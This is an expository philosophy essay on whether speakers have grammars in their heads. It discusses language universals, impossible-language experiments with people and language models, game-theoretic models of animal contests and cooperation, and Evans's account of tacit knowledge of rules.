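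Chomsky can fairly reply that a device which always builds structure-dependent rules is more plausible than one that depends on a word for red. That gives his conclusion some support, but the support now comes from a judgement about which devices are plausible rather than from the child's lack of evidence. Chomsky later proposed something a little like Stich's device. In his 1981 theory of parameters, languages differ in the settings of a limited number of binary switches. If one switch controls several features, a child could acquire some of them without evidence for each, and those features could still vary between languages. Evans and Levinson think this theory's predictions about acquisition and language change have failed.

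The inference also fails in the other direction, since an inborn ability can disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* gives an example from speech sounds. Hindi distinguishes two consonants that differ in where the tip of the tongue goes. Infants in English-speaking homes can hear the difference, but English-speaking adults can't. A survey of adult languages could miss an ability that every child starts with.

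### A common ancestor

Even a feature that speakers of every living language really share might not be necessary. Stich credits Putnam with suggesting that all existing languages may descend from a single lost language. If that language had F, its descendants might all have inherited it, and people could still be able to learn languages without F.

In Putnam's case, speakers do have F, and the mistake is to think that human nature requires it. F is therefore not an artifact of method, as it is in the toy case, where linguists put F into the grammars and speakers might not have it at all.

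The surviving languages are a poor sample for ruling this out. Evans and Levinson put their number at about 7,000, in 300 or 400 groups, and estimate that people have spoken at least half a million languages over time. The living ones are therefore less than 2 percent of the total, and they aren't a random sample, since conquest and colonisation affected which ones survived. Linguists have good descriptions of only about a tenth of them, so nearly all claims about what a human language can be like rest on 500 languages at most. Joseph Greenberg, who founded the modern search for universals by comparison, based his list on 30.

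### When resemblance is a good guide

A defender of Chomsky can reply to Stich that if all learners share the same inborn equipment, evidence from Japanese also bears on English, so it makes sense for linguists to make grammars resemble one another. The toy case shows when this reply works.

Suppose a linguist thinks there is an even chance that shared equipment gives the speakers of all five languages the same kind of grammar. Otherwise, the speakers of each language have one of the four kinds at random. Before she has any evidence, the probability that speakers of the second language have F is 1/4. Then experiments on learning, say, show that speakers of the first language definitely have F. The probability for the second language is now

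(1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8

She is right to prefer F for the second language. But if she had chosen F for the first language by tossing coins, the probability for the second would still be 1/4. Because the languages resemble each other, evidence about one can count as evidence about the other, but she must first have evidence about at least one of them. And if she assumed shared equipment to choose the five grammars, she can't then use their agreement as evidence for that assumption.

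So the reply justifies the linguists' practice only where they have independent evidence about at least some speakers. Stich's objection is strongest where a chain of grammars starts with one that somebody chose for its elegance or because it suited English.

### Universals without a choice of grammar

Linguists can also test for universals without first deciding which grammar speakers have. Martin Haspelmath (2020), in *General linguistics must be based on universals*, contrasts two ways of comparing languages. In one, linguists describe mental grammars as arrangements of innate building blocks, so a detailed study of Russian can bear directly on every other language. In the other, which follows Greenberg, they compare languages using yardsticks defined independently of any one language's grammar.

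One of Haspelmath's examples is that the great majority of languages put the subject before the object. A linguist could define "subject" for this purpose as the expression for whoever acts on something, which in *The guard checked my pass* is *the guard*. She still needs translation to learn who acted, but translation doesn't determine which expression comes first. Subjects could therefore have turned out not to come before objects, and in a minority of languages they don't. This is a good answer to Quine about word order, but it concerns what people say, and a speaker's words might come in that order for many reasons. The supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia separates such descriptive generalisations from Chomsky's universals, which are claims about an inner system. We could learn much about what is innate only from Chomsky's kind, which is also the kind that requires a choice of grammar.

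Claims that all languages share some observable feature have often failed as linguists have studied more languages. In 1990 the psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom listed what they called "uncontroversial facts" about features common to all languages. Evans and Levinson give counterexamples to every item. Chinese and Malay don't mark tense. Kayardild, an Australian language, has no auxiliaries, words like English *is* and *will*. Riau Indonesian uses neither fixed word order nor marking on nouns to distinguish subject from object. Evans and Levinson conclude that there are "vanishingly few universals" in the sense of features that all languages exhibit.

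They accept that many patterns recur, and explain them as stable solutions to several design problems at once, influenced by history and by the limits of human thought. On this view, the patterns are partly psychological but don't require an inborn grammar. Their survey doesn't refute claims about hidden structure, since a language can have a hidden feature and show no sign of it. For this reason, they regard some claims about Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the inborn part of grammar, as unfalsifiable. A linguist who claims that hidden features are universal, instead of audible ones, avoids their counterexamples but is more vulnerable to Stich's objection.

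Francis Lin (2017), in *A refutation of universal grammar*, goes further and argues that Chomsky's research method cannot lead to the discovery of any innate universals. A critic replied in 2020 that Lin contradicts himself by confusing Universal Grammar as a theoretical construct with Universal Grammar as a real entity. The distinction is fair, but the difficulty remains, because Quine and Stich were asking what entitles linguists to infer the entity from the construct. Lin's conclusion still seems too strong. Linguists with a flawed way of choosing grammars could propose a universal that is real, and experiments on learning could then support it.

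### Teaching people impossible rules

According to Stich, the best test would be to show that children cannot learn a first language that lacks the feature. He hoped nobody would ever perform this test.

In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults rules from languages that were new to them, including Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that depended on counting words. An invented rule might put *not* after the third word of every sentence, whatever the words were. No known language works this way. Learning the real rules engaged Broca's area, a brain region long associated with language, while learning the invented ones engaged regions involved in more general problem-solving.

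However, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that the subjects learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. This suggests that people can learn such rules, which counts against calling them impossible. The difference in brain activity is still interesting, but the subjects were adults, whose brains might have become specialised for structure-dependent rules through a lifetime of using them. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether Broca's area has a distinct role in grammar.

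In 1995 the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli described a man called Christopher, whose IQ scores ranged from 42 to 76 but who had some competence in more than a dozen languages, from Welsh to Hindi. He picked up new languages remarkably fast, yet he couldn't learn an artificial one that broke proposed universal constraints. Smith and Tsimpli took this as a sign of a separate language faculty. The psychologist Elizabeth Bates answered that Christopher might have been unusually interested in languages and have put far more effort into them than other people do. It is also hard to generalise from one man who already knew so many ordinary languages.

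### Teaching machines impossible languages

Language models can be trained on impossible languages, an experiment Stich hoped no one would perform on a child. Chomsky and several colleagues had said that such models learn possible and impossible languages equally well and therefore reveal nothing about human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained copies from scratch on ordinary English and on altered versions of the same text. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in others they reversed all or part of each sentence. In another, they put a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural four words after the verb instead of immediately after it.

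They compared the models by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. For each language, they trained five models from different random starting points and tested them on samples of 10,000 sentences. The models reached lower perplexities in fewer training steps on English than on the impossible versions.

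Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used the same approach on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each language in six ways, giving 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible version of it. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of them, when chance would give 27 on average. Its performance also varied more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder for the model than every impossible version of the other seven languages.

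The total of 28 combines uneven results. When the researchers swapped neighbouring words throughout a sentence, the model preferred the real language in eight cases out of nine. When they reversed whole sentences, it preferred the real language in only two. A reversed sentence keeps every word next to its old neighbours, so the change should make little difference to a learner that relies mainly on nearby words. That reliance suits human languages, where words that predict each other tend to be close together, but it isn't a bias towards structure-dependent rules. The linguist Tim Hunter had criticised the original study in 2025 for not comparing its impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. The study's ordinary marker came directly after the verb, so a learner could also get it right without identifying any phrases.

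Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they split text into pieces differently from Kallini's group and used different training settings, which might explain part of the disagreement. They argue that a real preference for human languages shouldn't depend on such choices. That seems right if the preference is supposed to explain why no human language has ever used certain rules.

The evidence from larger models is even less clear. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took models of up to 14 billion parameters (mostly weights), already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trained them further on the altered English. The table gives the percentage by which each alteration raised perplexity over the matching version of ordinary English.

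| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random shuffle for every sentence | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Same shuffle for all sentences of a given length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Words reversed after a marker | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The counting rule, the one most like Musso's, barely lowers the biggest model's performance. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to scale. But most of it appears between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which differ in much more than size, and the models that did well had already been trained on English. They may have learned the counting rule as a small change to a language they had already learned, as Musso's adults perhaps did. Neither result shows how a learner would handle such a language as a first language.

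Researchers also disagree about what these results would mean for people. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that if language models can learn even some impossible languages, they can't be an adequate account of how humans learn. Another critique, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), cites Musso's brain results to argue that humans make a distinction that the models don't. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, reply that humans may not be limited to possible languages either. They think the models show that a learner can have soft preferences, many of them useful outside language, that make human languages easier to learn without making other languages unlearnable. If Futrell and Mahowald are right, a universal could be a real product of how people learn even if people have no rule for it in their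 heads.

The experiments partly avoid Stich's problem, since researchers can reverse English sentences without choosing a grammar of English, but they still have to decide which languages are impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that linguists still have no solid theory of this, and that the ranking of impossible languages in the 2024 study was arbitrary. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes refining models until they separate the two kinds better, and then perhaps using them as evidence about doubtful cases. This risks circularity. If researchers keep the models that agree with their list of impossible languages, the models' results on new languages will partly reflect the assumptions behind the list, just as a grammar chosen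 for its resemblance to other grammars repeats their features. To find out whether a refined model has learned anything about people, researchers would have to check its predictions against human learners whose results weren't used to refine it.

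## Do animals that behave as game theory predicts represent a game?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists developed it for people, who can sometimes work out what a rival is likely to do. Since the 1970s biologists have also used it to explain how spiders, crabs and deer fight, although these animals don't know game theory. Someone who doubts that speakers have grammars in their heads might argue by analogy that if game theory can describe and even explain what spiders do without the spiders representing it, perhaps a grammar can do the same for speakers.

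Spiders make a better comparison than planets, which have nothing to gain from their orbits. An animal that fights when fighting benefits it and retreats when it doesn't seems to be making good decisions. Biologists can explain these decisions without supposing that the animal works them out, although that is a natural assumption. They have also run experiments to find out what the animals do instead.

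### Hawks and Doves

In the simplest model of animal fighting, two animals compete for a resource such as food. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove threatens, but runs away if the other animal attacks. Winning raises an animal's fitness, roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave, by V, and an injury lowers it by C. Here V is 2 and C is 8. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left.

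| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 8, which averages −3. When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or nothing. If a fraction p of the population are Hawks and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

Hawk: −3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 5p

Dove: 0p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − p

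The two average payoffs are both 0.75 when p is 0.25. In general, the stable share of Hawks is V/C, as long as the harm from an injury (C) is greater than the value of the prize (V).

Suppose animals inherit a tendency to be Hawks or Doves. If only 10 percent are Hawks, Hawks average 1.5 and Doves 0.9, so Hawks leave more offspring and become more common. If half are Hawks, Hawks average −0.5 and Doves 0.5, so Hawks become rarer. The population settles at a quarter Hawks through natural selection, without any animal calculating the payoffs. If the animals could agree on a plan, they would all be Doves and get 1 each. But a single Hawk among them would get 2, and its descendants would spread.

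Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, calls a strategy evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives can't spread in a population that has adopted it. A strategy here is just a way of behaving. Write E(J, I) for the average payoff of strategy J against strategy I. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
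- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost everyone meets I, so the strategy that does better against I does better overall. If the two do equally well against I, the rare meetings with J determine which does better.

The strategy "play Hawk a quarter of the time, at random" passes this test. Hawk, Dove and the random strategy itself all earn 0.75 against it, so the second condition applies. The random strategy earns more against a Hawk than another Hawk would (−0.75 rather than −3) and more against a Dove than another Dove would (1.25 rather than 1), so it resists both.

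Maynard Smith thought game theory was in one respect easier to apply to animals than to people. A theorist who studies human conflict has to put money, injury and death on one scale of preference, and it is hard to see how. For animals, the theorist can score each outcome by how much it contributes to reproduction. The animal doesn't need preferences that match those scores, or any preferences at all.

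### Different animals, same statistics

The Hawk-Dove model predicts how often animals in a population will attack, but not whether individuals differ in their behavior. Maynard Smith points out that a stable population might contain animals that always attack and animals that never do, in the right proportions, or it might consist of identical animals that each attack at random with the right probability. A biologist who sees attacks in a quarter of cases can't tell which kind of population she is watching until she has watched the same individuals several times.

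Even then, an animal that attacks only some of the time might have a fixed rule that depends on circumstances, such as "attack if you haven't eaten since morning", rather than behaving at random. If that were true a quarter of the time, and had nothing to do with the rival's condition or the value of the prize, the animal would attack as often as one that attacked at random with a probability of one quarter. The biologist could show that the rule was conditional by finding the circumstance, but if she didn't find one, she couldn't be sure that there was none.

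Contests over territory show how easily this could happen. Maynard Smith proved that animals can settle contests by any difference they both recognise, even one that has no effect on who would win a fight. One such rule is "fight if you were here first, and leave if you weren't". With the payoffs above, animals that follow this rule get 1 on average against each other. A Hawk would average −0.5 against them and a Dove 0.5, so neither can spread. An observer who didn't record which animal arrived first would see each one stand its ground in half its contests and leave in the rest, as if it had tossed a coin. The opposite rule, on which the first to arrive gives way, is just as stable in the model, so we can't tell from the theory which of the two a population will have.

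Maynard Smith's main example makes a related point about complexity. In what he calls a display, two animals threaten each other without fighting, and the one that continues longer wins. Both pay for the time they spend. No fixed limit is stable, because a rival could always hold out a little longer, or could give up at once if the limit were so high that winning wasn't worth the cost. The stable strategy is to choose the limit at random, with a probability density of

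p(x) = (1/v)e^(−x/v)

where v is the value of winning and x is the cost at which the animal will give up. If winning is worth 2, about 37 percent of animals will be willing to pay more than 2, and about 14 percent more than 4.

Every limit on how long you stay does equally well if your rival gives up at a constant rate of 1/v per unit of cost. Staying for a small extra cost d gives you a d/v chance of winning a prize worth v, so your expected gain is d, which equals the extra cost.

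An animal can fit the exponential formula without doing anything sophisticated. It only needs a constant chance of giving up at each moment, however long the display has gone on. Alternatively, each animal might be born with a fixed limit on how long it displays, and the formula would describe how these limits vary across the population. Maynard Smith uses this second possibility to defend a more elaborate strategy against the objection that it is too complex to evolve. A population can carry out the strategy even if each member has only a simple habit.

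He found some support for the display model in a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. As the model predicts, their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. But in the model, an animal's limit doesn't depend on its rival's strength. *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* (Scientific American, 2019), by the biologists Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood, lists Siamese fighting fish among the animals that do assess each other's fighting ability, and reports that they are more aggressive towards more formidable opponents. The fish could therefore fit both of the model's predictions while using information that the model leaves out.

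### Does a fighting animal compare itself with its rival?

Most contests end because one animal gives up, and biologists have worked hard to find out why. One possibility is *mutual assessment*, in which each animal compares its own fighting ability with its rival's and leaves if it finds it is weaker. Another is *self-assessment*, in which each animal gives up when it reaches its own limit and knows nothing about its rival. The weaker animal usually has the lower limit, so it usually loses under either explanation.

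Mutual assessment predicts that badly matched fights should be short, because a large difference in strength should be easier to notice than a small one. Biologists typically use body size as a measure of strength, and for years they found that in nearly every species they studied, fights were shorter when the size difference was greater. Many concluded that all animals could size up their rivals.

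In *The mismeasure of animal contests*, Taylor and Elwood (2003) showed that this pattern can arise without any comparison. For example, suppose four animals have sizes 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each will fight for as many minutes as its size. Every contest then lasts until the smaller animal reaches its limit.

- Size difference of 2: the pairs are 4 and 6, 6 and 8, and 8 and 10. The contests last 4, 6 and 8 minutes, an average of 6.
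- Size difference of 4: the pairs are 4 and 8, and 6 and 10. The contests last 4 and 6 minutes, an average of 5.
- Size difference of 6: the only pair is 4 and 10. The contest lasts 4 minutes.

The average falls from 6 to 5 to 4 as the difference grows, though no animal has compared anything. This happens because the loser can only be much smaller than the winner if it is small, and small animals give up early. Taylor and Elwood argued that many published studies might have mistaken this effect of the loser's size for an effect of the difference. The animals in those studies might not have compared sizes, even though the correlation was real.

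To solve this, they proposed looking at the winner and the loser separately. If the loser is tracking only its own condition, an animal of size 4 will last 4 minutes against any of the others. If it is comparing itself with its rival, it will leave sooner when the rival is bigger. An early study of stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes are on the ends of long stalks, had concluded that rivals settle contests by comparing their stalks. When researchers reanalysed the study in this way, they no longer found evidence of comparison. Fights lasted longer when the loser was larger, but the winner's size made no difference.

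Elwood had already seen this pattern in 1990 in amphipods, small shrimp-like animals whose males try to pull females away from rival males. Other biologists largely dismissed the result as an oddity. The pattern also appeared later in the spider *Metellina mengei*, whose males stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs side by side. The winner's size didn't affect how long the contest lasted, so the display seems not to have affected the loser's decision, even though the males look as if they are measuring themselves against each other.

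### When the winner's size does matter

Mutual assessment predicts that fights get shorter as winners get larger. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, point out that finding this pattern isn't enough to show mutual assessment, because a larger rival may simply hurt more. In the *cumulative assessment* model, which Robert Payne published in 1998, an animal gives up when its total costs, including those its rival inflicts, reach a limit. A bigger rival brings it to that limit sooner, even if the animal never judges the rival's size.

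We can give the four animals each of these decision rules in turn. Under self-assessment, an animal fights for as many minutes as its size. Under mutual assessment, a fight lasts 8 minutes, less one minute for each unit of difference in size. Under cumulative assessment, an animal gives up when its total strain reaches 12 times its size, and each minute adds 2 for its own effort plus the size of its rival. An animal of size 4 can therefore tolerate 48, and against a rival of size 6 it accumulates 8 a minute and gives up after 6 minutes. The table gives the length of some contests in minutes.

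| Sizes of the two animals | Self-assessment | Mutual assessment | Cumulative assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 and 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The first three rows distinguish self-assessment from the other two rules, which both make fights shorter as the rival gets bigger. The last two rows distinguish those two rules from each other. If animals compare sizes, two equally large rivals will fight for as long as two equally small ones, since the size difference is zero in both fights. If each animal has a limit that rises with its size, the large pair will fight for longer.

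Biologists can also look at how a fight develops. In the sequential assessment model, the leading model of mutual assessment, a fight is a series of increasingly accurate and risky measurements. Animals should therefore move from mild to dangerous behaviour in steps, and keep the intensity constant within each step. In the cumulative model, intensity can rise and fall. In a study of fallow deer that Briffa and Elwood cite, males jumped and clashed head-on less often as fights went on, which fits a self-assessment model better than a mutual one.

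Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, combined results from many species. Contests lasted longer when losers were better fighters, but there was no overall relationship between winners' fighting ability and contest length. Among evenly matched rivals, contests lasted longer when both were strong. Both results favour self-assessment, and the second is hard to explain if animals only compare their own strength with their rival's. But in most species, Pinto and colleagues also found behaviour that didn't fit the assumptions of the self-assessment models, so we can't yet conclude that those models describe what most animals do.

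Some animals seem to use information about their rivals. Arnott found that pigs use mutual assessment but need experience of contests to become good at it. Piglets that had mixed with another litter before weaning had shorter contests with strangers later. In hermit crabs, which fight over shells, the use of such information depends on the crab's role. The attacker bangs its shell against the defender's and seems to learn little or nothing about the defender, but the way it attacks influences the defender's decision to give up. Mangrove killifish appear to compare themselves with their rivals while displaying, and then to rely on their own condition once a fight starts (Hsu, Cheng and colleagues, 2008, *Switching assessment strategy during a contest*).

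Chapin and colleagues (2019), in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, argue that biologists shouldn't assign each species to one category, because an animal can change how it assesses rivals from one contest to the next, or even during a contest. If so, an average over many fights might not describe any single fight. Leimar (2019) maintains in *Game theory models of animal contests*, a published comment on that paper, that contestants do gain information, and that this is a major part of why they so often settle conflicts with little effort or injury.

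### Crickets that lose to nobody

Contest lengths are indirect evidence about what happens inside an animal. Researchers can learn more by changing what an animal can perceive or do. *The Decision to Fight or Flee* (Stevenson and Rillich, 2012) describes experiments in which researchers blackened the eyes of some field crickets and disabled the mouthparts of others. Crickets with either handicap won about as often as usual against healthy rivals. But blinded crickets won 98 percent of their fights against crickets with disabled mouthparts.

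The cumulative model explains this. The blinded cricket can't see its rival's threats, and its rival can't bite properly, so little happens to it that would make it give up. The other cricket sees the threats and feels the bites, so it reaches its limit first, even though it isn't obviously weaker. When both crickets had disabled mouthparts, blackened eyes and clipped claws, they fought for minutes instead of seconds.

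Later, in *Losing without Fighting* (Rillich and Stevenson, 2017), the same researchers treated male crickets without a rival present. They stroked each cricket's antennae with an antenna cut from another male, imitating the start of a fight, and then blew two brief puffs of air at the sensory organs on its rear. The puffs were too weak to make it run away. Ten minutes later they put it in an arena with an aggressive rival. Of the treated crickets, 85 percent retreated at once, compared with 15 percent of untreated ones. The puffs had no effect if they came without the stroking or before it.

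They also found that the treatment made crickets submissive only if their bodies could produce nitric oxide, a gas that acts as a signal between cells. A drug that released nitric oxide could replace the puffs, but it too worked only in combination with the stroking. So a cricket can start behaving like a loser without having fought. It apparently adds up unpleasant events that follow contact with another male, including puffs of air.

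These experiments tested only one species of cricket in a laboratory, but they provide much more evidence about the cause of the decision than contest lengths could. They also show that the usual labels do little to identify the mechanism, since different labels can describe the same one. Briffa and Elwood classify cumulative assessment as self-assessment, because the animal responds to its own accumulated costs. Rillich and Stevenson say that crickets assess only their opponents, because those costs come from what the opponent does.

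A similar difficulty arises in a dispute over how clever a fighting animal has to be. In *Understanding how animals fight with Lloyd Morgan's canon*, Elwood and Arnott (2012) appeal to the principle that we shouldn't explain behaviour by a complicated mental process when a simpler one would do. They argue that most animals probably can't compare their own ability with a rival's, and that some may not even be able to perceive their own displays. Instead, an animal could just add up everything that affects its motivation to fight. In *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*, Fawcett and Mowles (2013) reply that very simple mechanisms can make an animal sensitive to its rival's ability as well as its own.

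Fawcett and Mowles seem right about that, and the crickets are a good example. But their reply makes mutual assessment a less interesting claim about what happens inside the animal. If an animal "assesses" its rival whenever the rival's strength affects its decision, then assessment no longer implies that anything in the animal represents the rival's strength, let alone that the animal compares two such representations.

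Even an animal that compared itself with its rival wouldn't be representing the game. It would need only some measure of relative strength and a tendency to leave when that measure showed it was weaker. The theorist's explanation also includes the payoffs, the alternative strategies and the proof that none of those strategies could spread. None of the hypotheses that biologists are testing requires the animal to represent any of these. The hypotheses differ in which facts about a contest the animal responds to.

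### Sticklebacks and tit-for-tat

In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski reported an experiment that seemed to show fish following a famous strategy from game theory. When a predator appears, a few small fish often leave the shoal and swim towards it in short bursts. These inspectors learn how dangerous the predator is, and nearby fish benefit from that information. Only the inspectors take the risk, which is smaller for each if they go together.

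Dugatkin and Alfieri (1991), in *Tit-For-Tat in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, set out the payoffs for two fish. Let B be the benefit of inspection and C the cost. If both inspect, each gets B − C/2. If only one does, it gets B − C and the other gets B. If neither does, both get nothing. With B = 3 and C = 4, each fish gets 1 if both inspect and 0 if neither does. If only one inspects, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. Each fish does better by staying behind, whatever the other does, but both do better if they inspect together than if they both stay behind. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

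When the same two players meet repeatedly, one good strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating the first time and then doing whatever the partner did last. Milinski used mirrors to give single sticklebacks an apparent companion as they approached a predator. A mirror parallel to the tank made the companion seem to swim beside the fish all the way to the predator, while an angled mirror made it seem to fall behind and turn away. The sticklebacks came closer to the predator with the parallel mirror, as tit-for-tat predicts. Dugatkin found the same with guppies the following year.

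In 1990 John Lazarus and Neil Metcalfe questioned whether predator inspection has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they and Milinski debated other explanations of the fish's behaviour. Dugatkin and Alfieri's payoffs give some reason to doubt that it does. They define the dilemma as requiring that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. But on their payoffs, a fish that takes turns gets B on one visit and B − C on the other, a total of 2B − C, which is exactly what it would get by going with its partner both times. This is a small failure, since the requirement would be met if going together were slightly safer than they assumed. Still, the failure shows that the mirror experiments could not establish which game the fish were in, because Milinski observed how close the fish swam, and the payoffs came from a theory about what swimming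 closer is worth.

A mirror image is also an odd partner, because its movements depend on the fish's own. Milinski, Külling and Kettler (1990), in *Tit for Tat*, used live partners seen through a one-way mirror. They again found that sticklebacks moved closer to a predator, this time a trout, when their companion did.

Dugatkin and Alfieri paired live guppies for three days at a time. On the first day, one fish usually went closer to the predator than its partner. On the second and third days, it went only about as far as its partner had gone on the first. When it got a new partner, it went further again. The more timid fish didn't look bolder after the first day, as it should have if the bolder fish's change was only a chance effect of classifying the fish by their first day's behaviour. The two fish also didn't settle at a distance between their first-day positions, as they might have if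 they just wanted to stay together.

Stephens, Anderson and Benson (1997), in *On the spurious occurrence of Tit for Tat*, used mosquitofish to test a simpler explanation, that each fish approaches the predator for its own reasons and also tries to stay near its companion. Such a fish would advance or hold back when its companion did, without keeping any record of who had cooperated. They first repeated the mirror experiment and got the usual result. Then they measured the two habits separately, by watching pairs with no predator in view and single fish with no companion in view. The two effects added together were enough to account for how often real pairs made moves that looked like tit-for-tat.

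This undermines the mirror experiments as evidence for tit-for-tat, because a fish with the two habits would produce the same results. But the two habits don't explain why a guppy would hold back the next day with the same partner and then go forward with a new one. Those guppies may have remembered something about their partners. Dugatkin and Alfieri suggest that a guppy needs to remember only that its partner trailed behind, not how far it went.

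Such a guppy would have some record of its partner's behaviour, which a fish that merely stays close doesn't need. It still wouldn't have a record of the game. Tit-for-tat doesn't include B or C, and a fish could follow it just as well in a situation that wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The reciprocity controversy*, Carter (2014) complains that sceptics about reciprocity in animals often assume it requires sophisticated thought, and argues that even fungi and plants enforce mutual benefit. If he is right, reciprocity could be common in nature and still be very weak evidence about what animals represent.

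### Selection and learning

The analogy refutes one argument for grammars in the head, that speakers must contain the grammar because it predicts what they say. Game theory can correctly predict what animals do, and even explain why they do it, when the animals contain only a limit on costs or a habit of staying close to their companions. Researchers needed separate experiments to discover what the animals do contain. Devitt's example of honeybees supports the same conclusion, because their dances obey a rule that the bees may not represent.

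The comparison with animals is less helpful in explaining how a speaker comes to fit a grammar. A cricket can fight sensibly without knowing why its behaviour is sensible, because crickets that fought less sensibly left fewer descendants. The trial and error took place over generations rather than within any one cricket. Selection might similarly explain a feature that all speakers share, and that feature wouldn't need to exist as a rule in anyone's mind. But selection can't explain why a particular child speaks Danish, since she could have learned Japanese with the same genes. She must have acquired whatever fits her to Danish during her own life, mostly from what she heard.

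So a defender of inner grammars can fairly say that a speaker, unlike a cricket, must contain some lasting effect of having heard one language and not another. The contrast isn't absolute, since pigs also need experience before they can judge their rivals well. Learning can also resemble selection. A child might try out ways of speaking and keep the ones that worked. Her speech would then fit Danish because of changes inside her, even though none of those changes was a rule that a grammarian would recognise.

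## What must be true inside a system for it to represent a rule?

A child who grows up speaking Danish must differ inside from one who grows up speaking Japanese, but the difference might not be a set of rules. Philosophers disagree about how much it takes for an inner state to amount to having a rule. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans invented a language small enough to test their answers on.

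The language has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". *Fa* therefore means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

The philosopher Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two theories of this language. One has 100 axioms and simply lists every sentence with its meaning. The other has 21 axioms, one for each word and one for combining them:

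- *a* refers to John (and so on for the other nine names).
- *F* is true of whatever is bald (and so on for the other nine predicates).
- A sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of what its name refers to.

Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories. A *phrasebook speaker* is someone who has memorised the hundred sentences one at a time, and a *dictionary speaker* is someone who has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand the same hundred sentences, but the 21-axiom theory seems to describe something in the dictionary speaker that the phrasebook speaker lacks.

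### A pattern with no inner copy

By the least demanding criterion, a system represents a rule as long as the rule captures a real pattern in what the system does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended something like this. In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, he recalled a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because it let an opponent predict that they would get to chase the queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the program amounted to the rule "get the queen out early".

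Suppose a chess program rates each position by counting the squares its pieces can move to. At the start of a game the queen can't move at all, but from the middle of an empty board it can reach 27 squares. The program will tend to bring the queen out early, although its code contains no rule about queens or about the opening. In an unusual position where coming out would leave the queen with fewer moves, a program that followed a rule to bring the queen out early would still do so, but the counting program wouldn't.

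In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing them item by item. The 21-axiom theory passes this test because it replaces 100 axioms with 21. With a thousand names and a thousand predicates, 2,001 axioms would replace a million. But the pattern is in which sentences have which meanings, so it is as clear in the phrasebook speaker's understanding as in the dictionary speaker's.

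Dennett also thought that two different patterns might fit a person's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about which one described her real beliefs. His criterion is reasonable for deciding whether a description is worth using. But it doesn't distinguish between the two speakers, whose difference is as real as that between memorising a times table and learning to multiply.

### Forgetting a name

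Evans set a stricter condition: a speaker tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory only if she has a separate disposition for each word, and each disposition is a real inner state that helps cause her judgements. She would have twenty of these states. Two combine to explain how she understands any one sentence, and each helps explain how she understands ten sentences. A speaker who tacitly knew the list would instead have a hundred states, one for each sentence.

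Evans thought learning could provide evidence of which states a speaker has. If a learner already grasps that one part of a sentence names somebody and the other describes him, ten well-chosen sentences can introduce every word: *Fa*, *Gb*, *Hc* and so on. A dictionary speaker will then understand the other ninety without having heard them, while a phrasebook speaker will have to learn each one separately.

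Forgetting could provide evidence too. If the dictionary speaker forgets *a*, she loses all ten sentences that contain it. If she forgets both *a* and *F*, she loses nineteen, because *Fa* contains both. The phrasebook speaker could lose any ten sentences. If she forgot ten of the hundred at random, the chance that all ten shared a word would be about 1 in 870 billion, because only twenty of the roughly 17.3 trillion possible sets of ten do.

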